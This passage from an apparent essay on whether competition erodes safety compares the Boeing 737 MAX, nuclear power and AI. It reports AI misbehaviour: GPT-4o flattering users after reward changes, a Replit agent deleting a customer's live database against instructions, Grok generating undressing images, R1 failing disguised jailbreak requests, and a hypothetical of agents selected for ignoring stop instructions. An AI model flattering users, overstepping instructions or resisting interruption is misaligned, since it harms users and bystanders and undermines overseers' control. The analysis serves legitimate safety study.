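Because anyone can download an open-weight model such as R1, the lag between the best closed and open models roughly measures how long a leader keeps an advantage. The research organization Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that open models had trailed by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it estimated an average lag of about three months. The two estimates used different methods, so comparing them may overstate how much the lag shrank. Test results may also make followers look closer to the leader than they are, because followers know which tests people will compare.

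### What comes along with a copied method

An incentive explanation fits the spread of reasoning models well, because someone at every company looked at the results and decided to spend the money. But people who copy a method also get effects they didn't choose.

R1-Zero mixed languages in the middle of its reasoning, and DeepSeek corrected this with a small loss in performance. Another fault was harder to detect from mathematics scores. Vectara, a company that measures how often models invent things when they summarize a document, found invented material in 14.3 percent of R1's summaries, against 3.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model built on the same base. The gap between o1 and GPT-4o was much smaller on Vectara's test, so a reasoning model does not have to invent so much more than an ordinary one. However, a developer who copied DeepSeek's training method to get R1's mathematical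 ability might also have copied its tendency to invent.

A copier can also match a rival's ability to reason without matching its resistance to misuse, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI's o1. Soon after the release of DeepSeek's R1, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania gave it 50 harmful requests, automatically disguised to get around refusals, and it blocked none. OpenAI's o1 preview blocked about three quarters. A buyer comparing only mathematics scores would not have seen this difference.

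The South American armies may have had the same trouble. In *Yesterday's Soldiers* (1983), the historian Frederick Nunn argued that European instructors taught them contempt for civilian politics along with drill and staff work. Argentina's government had invited the instructors because it wanted protection from Chile, but in 1930 General José Félix Uriburu, who had trained in Germany, led a coup. Argentina already had a tradition of military revolts, so the instructors were not solely to blame.

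Saying that reasoning models spread because "developers wanted better reasoning" preserves the cause but no longer predicts that invented facts could spread too. To restore that prediction, the explanation must add that the same method can bring both, and that developers who copy it check more carefully for better reasoning than for invented facts. A modest remedy might be to publish a method's known faults and their fixes in the same paper as the method. Developers who choose what to copy can use that information, unlike a blind filter.

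### What elimination among AI developers would look like

Showing that competition eliminates cautious developers, for example, would require a list of every company training large models at a given date and a record of how each behaved at the time. The cautious companies would have to close, or stop training models, more often than the rest, partly because of their caution, and the survivors would have to have kept their old practices. A cautious company that loosened its rules to avoid closing would have adapted under pressure, even if its fear of elimination was reasonable.

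The small number of leading developers makes such evidence hard to get. If there were eight companies, four of them cautious, and two closed, both would be cautious about one time in five by chance alone (4/8 × 3/7 ≈ 0.21). If four closed, all four would be cautious only one time in 70 by chance. Luck would then be a poor explanation, but it would be late to do anything about the problem.

Customers switching models would be weaker evidence. A company can lose half its users and still have the money and staff to copy whatever drew them away. Even when a company closes, investigators would need to find out where its staff went. If its engineers took their safety tests to a rival with looser standards, the company would be counted as eliminated even though its practices survived.

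What a government should do depends partly on whether careful developers are going out of business or copying careless rivals. If they are going out of business, praise won't save them, and the government would have to help them stay solvent or make carelessness cost their rivals more. If they are copying a careless rival because they believe carelessness put it ahead, an experiment showing that it would be just as far ahead with the safety checks left in might change their minds.

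## Aircraft and reactors, where competition did and did not erode safety

Companies can copy a rival's safety measures as well as its cheaper methods. In 1988 Airbus introduced the A320, whose computers keep pilots from flying it outside safe limits, and Boeing, Embraer and China's Comac have since built airliners with electronic controls too. Some early critics of nuclear power predicted that rival suppliers would rush to build cheap reactors and let standards slip, much as Hendrycks expects of AI developers. Boudry and Friederich, who question whether competition erodes safety, argue that nuclear power and aviation both became safer instead.

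### How much safer flying became

MIT professor Arnold Barnett measures the risk of flying in deaths per passenger boarding. As MIT News reported in *Study: Flying Keeps Getting Safer*, he and Jan Reig Torra found one death per 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement. In 1978, the United States let its airlines set their own fares and choose their routes. Over the next ten years, the worldwide risk fell to one death per 750,000 boardings, less than half the earlier rate. American airlines were only part of that total, but nothing in these figures suggests that price competition made flying more dangerous.

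IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board, 241 of them on Air India flight 171. Because one crash can change a year's figures so much, five-year averages are more informative. The average rate fell from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports a 60 percent fall in the fatal accident rate of jets between the last two decades, although it leaves out Air India 171 because investigators have not yet settled the cause.

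### What made flying safer

Boudry and Friederich attribute safer flying to a better understanding of physics, better engineering and regulation, and competition for passengers, who, they say, have mainly demanded safety. But passengers can learn very little from an airline's record. At the recent average rate, an airline with 200,000 flights a year would have a fatal accident about every 28 years, and an airline twice as dangerous would have one about every 14 years. Few passengers would notice the difference before choosing a ticket.

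Some passengers also fly with airlines that have poor safety records. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes Lion Air, a low-cost Indonesian carrier that the European Union barred from its airports between 2007 and 2016. During the ban, Lion Air was doing well enough to order 230 Boeing 737s for $22 billion, then the largest order in Boeing's history. Its passengers may not have known about the ban, or their alternative may have been a long ferry trip.

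Liability gives airlines a reason to prevent accidents even when passengers can't compare their safety records. Boudry and Friederich's example is Pan Am, which had serious security failures when a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988. Legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy, though it had been losing money for years before the bombing.

Accident investigation lets every airline learn from one airline's crash. Governments have agreed to investigate accidents and publish what they find, but IATA found that they had properly completed only 63 percent of the reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023. African governments completed 19 percent, and African airlines had the highest accident rate of any region in 2025. But a report helps only if somebody acts on it. Russia and its neighbors completed the largest share, 81 percent, and their airlines still had about twice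 the world's average accident rate.

Rules and inspections also seem to matter. In 2025, airlines registered under IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights, and other airlines had 2.55. Part of this gap may exist because well-run airlines are more willing to be audited. Barnett found that passengers in the group of countries with the worst safety records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the best group, although passengers in both groups presumably value their lives equally.

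Engineers made some kinds of accident much rarer. According to Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), better navigation displays and warnings of high ground cut the rate of fatal crashes into terrain by 87 percent from one generation of jets to the next. Electronic flight controls then cut the rate of fatal losses of control by 91 percent. Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its aircraft make 79 percent of the flights in the newest generation. Newer jets may also fly for richer airlines with better training, which could explain part of the improvement.

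Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture, and Barnett names training, collision-avoidance equipment and the work of American safety agencies. Neither lists passengers' choice of airline as a cause. Fear of crashes probably improved safety, but much of its effect would have come through governments and manufacturers, who could act on information that passengers didn't have.

### Reactors, whose customers seldom choose them

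Nuclear power is weaker evidence about how customers affect safety, because households cannot tell which power station their electricity comes from. Boudry and Friederich cite a 2007 study by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, who estimated that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power caused fewer than 0.1. These estimates show that nuclear power is much safer than coal, but not that reactors have become safer over time.

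Boudry and Friederich rely on core damage frequency for the trend. This is an estimate of how often a reactor's fuel would be damaged by overheating, which engineers calculate from the ways equipment could fail. Suppose a reactor loses cooling only if two pumps fail in the same year, and each fails in one year out of 100. If the failures are independent, the reactor will lose cooling in one year out of 10,000. But if a single flood can stop both pumps, the danger is much greater. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded backup generators at several reactors at once. An improving estimate is therefore good evidence about the failures engineers have thought of, but weaker evidence about those they haven't.

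Lack of competition did not protect the people living near Chernobyl, the site of the worst reactor accident, in 1986. The Soviet state ran the power stations and had no commercial rivals. In the United States, after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that operated reactors founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. Each had a selfish reason to do so, because another accident anywhere might have led the government to shut them all down. Boudry and Friederich report that some analysts now think nuclear regulation has become too strict and has slowed the replacement of dirtier fuels.

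### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, a model that had been carrying passengers for less than two years. In each crash, a faulty external sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

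Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo, a version of the A320 with more efficient engines that Airbus had begun selling in December 2010. American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, announced in July 2011 that it would take 260 aircraft from Airbus. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but within weeks it decided to put new engines on the 737, which would be quicker and cheaper. The new engines were larger and sat farther forward, so they tended to lift the nose in some steep maneuvers. To counteract this, Boeing added the MCAS software, which used only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle of the nose to the oncoming air.

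Airlines wanted the MAX to fly so much like the older 737 that their pilots could switch to it after a short course on a computer. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required training in a flight simulator instead. Southwest's first order was for 150 aircraft, so a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing $150 million on that order. In 2013, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more training, and they decided to describe it to outsiders as part of an existing system. In 2016, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who set the training requirements did not know that Boeing had since made the software much more powerful.

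Boeing had reason to know that pilots might not react in time. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. Boeing changed neither the design nor the training to address this, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. Managers also pressed employees to meet the schedule. In WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, Representative Rick Larsen, who helped lead the House investigation, said that managers had put countdown clocks in conference rooms.

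The FAA could have stopped this, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. They represented the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions. In a 2016 survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this conflict of interest among the committee's five main findings, along with production pressure, faulty design assumptions, concealment and Boeing's influence over the FAA.

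Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Boeing and the FAA said that the certification had followed the rules. But Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged.

Competition with Airbus contributed to these deaths, but restating the case in terms of incentives loses very little. Airlines wanted to save on training, Boeing wanted their orders, and the employees checking the design depended on Boeing for their jobs. Nobody wanted a crash, but people at Boeing knew about the danger and went ahead. Saying only that unsafe aircraft outcompete safe ones makes it hard to explain why Airbus, under the same competition, did not produce a similar disaster. By Boeing's figures, the MAX has had 0.27 fatal hull losses per million departures, while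 the 737s it replaced have had 0.08. Two crashes are too few for a precise rate, but investigators know what caused them.

Selection language draws attention to what the MAX inherited. It was the twelfth variant of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, and the original sat so low to the ground that engineers had little room for larger engines. An incentive explanation has to include this history, but it can also explain why Boeing kept the old design. Each new variant was cheaper to certify and easier to sell to airlines that already had 737 pilots.

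The restatement also leads to specific remedies. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and set penalties for interfering with the employees who certify an aircraft.

### When buyers reward safety

Buyers will push a company toward safer products if they can see the danger, bear the harm themselves, and can switch to another supplier. Airline passengers can see the danger only with a great deal of help. The airlines that bought the MAX couldn't see it because they didn't know how MCAS worked, and what they asked for made the aircraft less safe.

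| Buyer | Observes the danger | Bears the harm | Can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline passenger | Mostly through inspectors and investigators | Yes | On most routes |
| Airline buying the MAX | Not before the crashes | Partly | To one rival, after a long wait |
| Household using nuclear power | No | If it lives near the reactor | Seldom |
| Firm using an AI agent | If it checks the work | Partly | Yes, at some cost |

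In June 2019, three months after the MAX was grounded, the owner of British Airways announced that it intended to buy 200 of them. The announcement showed how weak the airlines' position was, since Airbus was the only other large supplier of such aircraft and had years of orders to fill.

In a 47-country survey published by the University of Melbourne and KPMG in 2025, 66 percent of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking it, and 56 percent said they had made mistakes because of it. They eventually discovered those mistakes, so users can observe at least some errors in ordinary work. Buyers are much less likely to discover how an agent would behave in a situation that comes up once in a million tasks. As with airlines, they would need someone to collect reports from many users.

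Developers can respond quickly when the harm falls on the customer. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, which sells programming tools, deleted a customer's live database after he told it to change nothing. He complained publicly, and within days Replit's chief executive apologized and announced that the company would keep live databases separate from the ones its agent experimented on. The customer could see the damage to his own data and could have switched to a competitor.

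The outcome was different when the harm fell on people who were not customers. Around the beginning of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to undress women in photographs, and it produced large numbers of these pictures. The users were getting what they wanted, and the women in the photographs had no purchases to withhold. xAI first limited the feature to paying subscribers, and blocked such edits more widely only after Indonesia and Malaysia cut off access to Grok and regulators elsewhere began to investigate.

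Businesses can change AI suppliers more easily than airlines can change aircraft, but most don't. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in the AI developer Anthropic, 11 percent of business customers had switched suppliers in the past year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Those who switched mostly wanted better performance. The low rate of switching does not prove that the other customers were locked in, because some may have been satisfied with their supplier.

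Developers do not always lose business after a public embarrassment either. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and about a week later the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. The department gave three other developers contracts of the same size and had probably chosen all four before the incident. Still, it had plenty of lawyers and engineers, and it went ahead after seeing the failure.

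These cases suggest that customer demand will make AI better at avoiding the mistakes that annoy customers. They give much less reason to expect that demand will protect other people, or prevent accidents so rare that no customer has seen one. Preventing those harms would require something like aviation's inspectors and investigators.

### Many uses and hidden workings

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors because it has so many uses. A reactor inspector can study a known list of failures, such as the loss of coolant. Governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can watch a few essential steps, such as uranium enrichment. AI, by contrast, could help someone make a biological weapon, concentrate power in a few hands, or seize computers and money for itself, and nobody can be sure they have listed every danger.

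They reply that a wide range of uses also brings a wide range of tests. Hospitals, banks and regulators will all reject systems that fail their tests, and each has some foresight. They see no reason why a wider range of uses should favor selfishness. They are right that adding uses does not by itself make selfish systems more successful, but many separate tests can all miss the same fault. A hospital may check whether an agent misreads scans and a bank whether it miscounts money, while neither checks whether it hides its mistakes.

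Boudry and Friederich also concede that deep learning systems are more opaque than aircraft. Engineers understand why an aircraft stays up, but they often can't explain why a deep learning system, which learns from examples instead of following written rules, gave a particular answer. Boudry and Friederich reply, as they did about potatoes, that selection isn't blind just because the people selecting don't understand how the thing they select works. Some plant breeders still use radiation to cause random mutations in seeds, then keep the plants they like without knowing which genes have changed.

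But as with the agents that cut corners, whether a trait that selectors can't see becomes more common depends on how it affects what they can see. Suppose a firm tests 100 agents and keeps the fastest 50, and 20 of the 100 have a hidden habit of ignoring instructions to stop. If the habit has nothing to do with speed, about 10 of the 50 survivors will have it, the same 20 percent as before. If it makes agents slower, perhaps only 4 will have it, or 8 percent. But if ignoring such instructions lets agents finish work faster, 16 may have it, or 32 percent, even though the firm still has complete control over which agents it keeps.

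So Boudry and Friederich are right that opacity alone does not favor selfish AI. But to show that opacity is harmless, they would need evidence that selfish habits don't improve the results that buyers measure. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested why such habits might improve results: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry quotes this in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) and objects that the argument rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motives are connected. Developers could test part of Russell's argument by measuring whether the agents that finish the most tasks also resist interruption.

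Boudry also writes there that the danger depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. The FAA controlled whether airlines in the United States could fly the MAX, and it approved the aircraft without fully understanding MCAS. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Once investigators had the flight recorders, they could trace the nose-down commands to one sensor and a few lines of logic, and engineers could rewrite that logic. An AI agent's records may show just as clearly what it did, but if nobody can find out why, its developer will not know whether the next version would do the same.

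## A chatbot update that flattered users, and outcomes nobody chose

In April 2025, OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, began flattering users. The behavior came from training, not from a faulty line of code that OpenAI could rewrite, and the company could only work out which changes to the training had probably caused it. OpenAI explained the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29 and at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on May 2. A company describing its own mistake may leave things out, but OpenAI did admit that it had gone ahead with the update despite some testers' doubts.

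### How the update reached users

ChatGPT was then running on GPT-4o. OpenAI updates the model partly by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, which reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

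The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed the model's memory of users and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

Harmless changes can add up. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. Each answer's total is a weighted average of its two scores.

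| Weight on users' approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

If the weight starts at 20 percent and two changes each add 10 points, a team that tests either change alone will find that training still favors candid answers, even though the two changes together make it favor flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests of the real update generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which the company tracked the ratings and habits of a small number of users who tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. No test before launch measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Managers launched the update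 despite the testers' impressions because users liked it.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Besides complimenting users, the new version endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday, OpenAI responded by changing the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to let testers' doubts block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

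### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that users got no transition period. Many protested. According to Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, some had treated the older models as therapists, friends or romantic partners. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, one user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reported that others announced they had canceled their subscriptions. Part of what they missed was GPT-4o's supportive, even complimentary, style.

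Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, although some business and education customers kept it in their customized chatbots until April 3. By its retirement in February, only 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). This figure understates its appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. If one user in twenty subscribed, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of subscribers.

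The protesters missed a milder version that many people still found agreeable, not the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier. Users may dislike flattery when it is blatant and like it in smaller amounts, or different users may want different things, so the two episodes don't show that users changed their minds about it.

### The April update, told twice

In the selection account, the population is the set of answers GPT-4o might write. These answers differ in how much they flatter, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more common. If flattering answers score better, flattery spreads, even if no user requests it and no engineer intends it. The A/B test then added selection between whole versions of the model, which also favored the flattering one.

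The incentive account explains the update by what OpenAI and its users wanted. OpenAI wanted satisfied users and treated a thumbs-up as a sign of satisfaction. Users enjoyed hearing that they were right and gave those answers a thumbs-up. OpenAI rewarded the model for such answers, saw that people liked the result, and released it.

| | Selection account | Incentive account |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what does the sorting? | Training sorts answers, and the A/B test sorts versions | Users rate answers, and OpenAI's staff choose the rewards and approve the launch |
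| Did anyone foresee the result or want it? | Staff knew of the risk, but nobody was aiming for flattery | OpenAI wanted approval, and users liked agreement |
| Do the losers vanish or change? | Candid answers become rarer, but the older version survives in storage | OpenAI stays in business and changes its tests |
| What would have altered the outcome? | A score that penalized flattery | Managers who trusted their testers over the A/B results |

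Taken alone, the selection account predicts that flattery will keep spreading as long as it raises approval. The flattery stopped within a week because people at OpenAI noticed it, disliked it and still had the old version to restore. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to respond this way when a bad trait appears.

The incentive account also has a gap. Rewarding user approval could have led to clearer or more accurate answers instead of flattery, since users like those too. To predict flattery, the account must add that people often approve of agreement and that training reinforces whatever goes along with approval. OpenAI's staff knew enough about both to have discussed the danger, so the gap is small if the account includes what they knew.

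### Experiments on flattering advice

OpenAI could react quickly because the flattery was so obvious. Milder flattery is harder to recognize, and it is widespread. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time.

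Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to find out how such answers affect people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI model over eight rounds. Some talked to a version that endorsed their actions and others to a version that disapproved. Afterwards, everyone rated themselves and the model on seven-point scales.

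Compared with the people who had met disapproval, those who talked to the flattering version:

- Rated themselves 25 percent higher on being in the right.
- Were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.
- Gave the model's answers a 9 percent higher rating for quality.
- Trusted the model more, both in its competence and in its integrity.
- Said they were 13 percent more likely to come back with similar questions.

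The other 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply. Their sense of being right increased more, by 62 and 43 percent. Neither a warmer tone nor being told whether the reply came from an AI or a human significantly changed how right they felt. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 percent of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a flattering one.

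The researchers acknowledge that no group received neutral advice, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite rather than from flattery making them more stubborn. Participants also reported only what they intended to do after one conversation, and people who say they would return to a chatbot may not do so.

Even so, the experiments help explain why the A/B test misled OpenAI. People who preferred the flattering version were reporting their experience accurately, but some of the harm fell on the other person in the quarrel, who was not there to give feedback. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy and that the market is unlikely to correct it. This seems too strong for extreme cases, since OpenAI withdrew its update without a regulator forcing it to. But they are probably right about the milder kind, which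 users often described as "objective" or "honest".

### Looking for results that nobody intended

Defenders of selection language could accept the incentive account of the April update and still argue that it misdirects investigators. An investigator who asks who wanted ChatGPT to flatter people will find engineers who wanted to make better use of feedback, managers who wanted satisfied customers, and users who wanted help with their problems. Since each of them has a sensible explanation, she may conclude that nothing went wrong. If she asks instead which answers the training made more common, she will examine the scores and find the flattery.

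*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this perspective to a whole society. It argues that people could lose their influence over the institutions they live under through a long series of ordinary improvements in AI, without any AI rebelling. People now influence institutions through explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. AI that replaces human work and thought can weaken both kinds of influence.

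Suppose a government collects 100 in taxes, 80 of it from wages and 20 from companies that own AI systems. A general strike that halves wages costs it 40, so it listens to the strikers. A generation later, 20 comes from wages and 80 from the companies. Strikes are still legal, but the same strike now costs the government only 10, so it can ignore the strikers.

Kulveit and colleagues describe this loss of influence in three domains:

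- In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the people who make business decisions, so people earn less and have less say over what companies produce.
- In culture, AI produces more of what people read, watch and talk to, and ideas can spread even if they serve people badly.
- In government, the state relies less on citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has less reason to respond to them.

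A loss in one domain can cause losses in the others. For example, companies that have grown rich from AI can pay for lobbying, and AI-generated media can affect how people vote on the rules for those companies.

Competitive pressure on companies and countries keeps the process going. Without it, people who disliked the results could stop handing work over to AI. The argument therefore depends on much the same premise as Hendrycks's, that competition will outweigh deliberate choice, but it does not require AI that deceives people or seeks power.

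The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback loops that make matters worse. He thinks it omits how people who saw their influence shrinking would interpret what was happening, organize and fight back. In the tax example, workers still have leverage in the early years, and some will understand that they are about to lose it. If they act then, they may change the outcome.

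Jedlička's objection shows that the decline isn't inevitable, though people won't always organize against it. In their best-known protest, ChatGPT's users tried to get an agreeable model back. Jedlička lists attachment among the social forces that could redirect the spread of AI, but attachment to a chatbot could also make people more dependent on it.

### Herders, neighbors and bank customers

Social scientists have long explained unintended results, usually without appealing to selection. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin described herders who share a pasture. Suppose there are ten of them, and an extra cow earns its owner 10 but eats grass worth 15 to the group, or 1.5 to each herder. The owner comes out 8.5 ahead, so he adds the cow. When all ten do the same, each gains 10 and loses 15. This is called a multipolar trap, and the herders can fall into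 it even if they all foresee the result.

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1971 that neighborhoods can become segregated even if nobody wants segregation. In one version of his model he placed two kinds of coin on a board and moved any coin that had too few neighbors of its own kind. Large separate clusters formed even when he required far fewer than half of a coin's neighbors to match it.

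He also studied how one departure can set off others. Suppose a street has ten Green families and ten Blue ones. Each Blue family will stay only if there are enough Blue households, counting its own. The least tolerant needs ten, the next needs nine, and so on down to the most tolerant, which would stay even as the only one. All ten are therefore content to live on a street that is half Green. Then the most tolerant family moves away for a job, and a Green family buys the house. Nine Blue families remain, so the one that needs ten leaves. Eight then remain, so the one that needs nine leaves too, and so on until the street is entirely Green.

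Each family made an understandable choice that changed the situation for the next, but a person who saw only the result might assume that the Blue families had refused to live near Green ones. Bank runs develop in a similar way. Jedlička recounts the sociologist Robert Merton's explanation that customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money.

Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction an externality. Flattering advice imposes one on the relative who never gets an apology. Much of *Gradual Disempowerment* can also be restated in terms of externalities. A company that replaces a clerk with software keeps the savings, while the slight loss in bargaining power is spread across all workers. Like the herder, the company has little reason to count its small share of the damage. Kulveit and colleagues themselves rely mostly on incentives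 when they discuss the economy and the state, and use the language of selection mainly for culture.

So an unintended result is no reason to prefer selection language, and explaining it by people's choices often points more directly to a remedy. For example, if the herders charged 15 for each extra cow, nobody would add one.

People also don't seem to need a theory of selection to notice trouble. OpenAI's testers sensed something was off, and the company saw the problem within days of launch because people were talking to the model.

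### Traits that nobody had in mind

The charge for cows works because the herders know that cows are the problem. They can see and count the cows, and they care about the grass. The Blue families know who lives on their street, even if they don't foresee where their moves will lead. In these explanations, people know what they are choosing between, and the surprising outcome comes from how their choices combine.

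Flattery in GPT-4o only partly fits this description. OpenAI did have the trait in mind, since it had a name for it and a policy against it. But no launch test measured flattery, so it didn't count against a version that flattered users. In economic terms, OpenAI was like a factory owner who knows about his smoke but pays nothing for it.

Selection explains more when the trait that spreads is one nobody has in mind. In a possible example, Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering answers were less likely than the critical ones to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view. A user who presses thumbs-up after asking about a fight with her sister is probably not thinking about how seldom the answer mentioned the sister, and the engineer sees only that she approved. If training rewards such answers, the chatbot may gradually stop mentioning other people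 in its advice without anyone having considered whether it should.

The experiment shows that flattery and neglect of the other person occur together, but not that user ratings produced either, because the researchers had set up one version of the model to flatter. To find out, someone would have to count how often a model mentions the other person before and after training on user ratings.

Incentive accounts have a partial answer in Goodhart's law, which Heylighen applies to AI: once people use a measure as a target, it stops being a reliable measure. Teachers whose pay depends on exam results, for example, may drill their pupils for the exam and neglect everything else. Those teachers usually know what they are neglecting and could tell an inspector who asked, but nobody at OpenAI could have reported a trait that none of them had thought of. An incentive account can include such a trait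 only by adding that training copies whatever happens to accompany approval, which is a description of selection.

The addition suggests a remedy that is easy to miss if we ask only what people wanted. Before training on users' ratings, a developer could measure many features of the rated answers, including ones nobody worries about, and check which ones correlate with approval. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers about quarrels never mention the other person's view, and users approve of 60 percent of these but only 45 percent of the rest. In the Price equation, the covariance between approval and this omission is positive, so training on the ratings may make the omission more common.

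A developer can check only the features that somebody has thought to measure. Testers who say a model feels slightly off can help find others, if someone asks them to go back through its answers and work out what bothered them.

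## AI developers' promises to pause, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI lost little by withdrawing its flattering update, because it could still offer the older version. A developer that stops work on its next model while rivals continue risks losing much more. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in 2023 to stop under certain conditions. It gave up much of that promise in February 2026, then delayed its next model that autumn anyway.

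### The pledge of 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. Scaling means making models more capable with more computing power or better algorithms. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy. It promised to stop scaling, or delay releasing new models, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures.

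Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

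Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), has a section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The appendix was still in the policy in July, after four more revisions.

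The change matters most when the race is close. If Anthropic's safeguards fell behind while it had a year's lead over its nearest rival, the promise would still have some force, but with only a month's lead Anthropic could continue development.

### Traps that need no selection

A developer that would like everyone to slow down but won't do so alone may be in a multipolar trap. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander popularized the idea in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He started from a remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about a dystopia that has no dictator and lasts even though everyone, including its leaders, hates it.

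Alexander imagined a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule or speaks against one. No citizen benefits from the shocks, but each is safer obeying as long as they all expect one another to enforce the rules.

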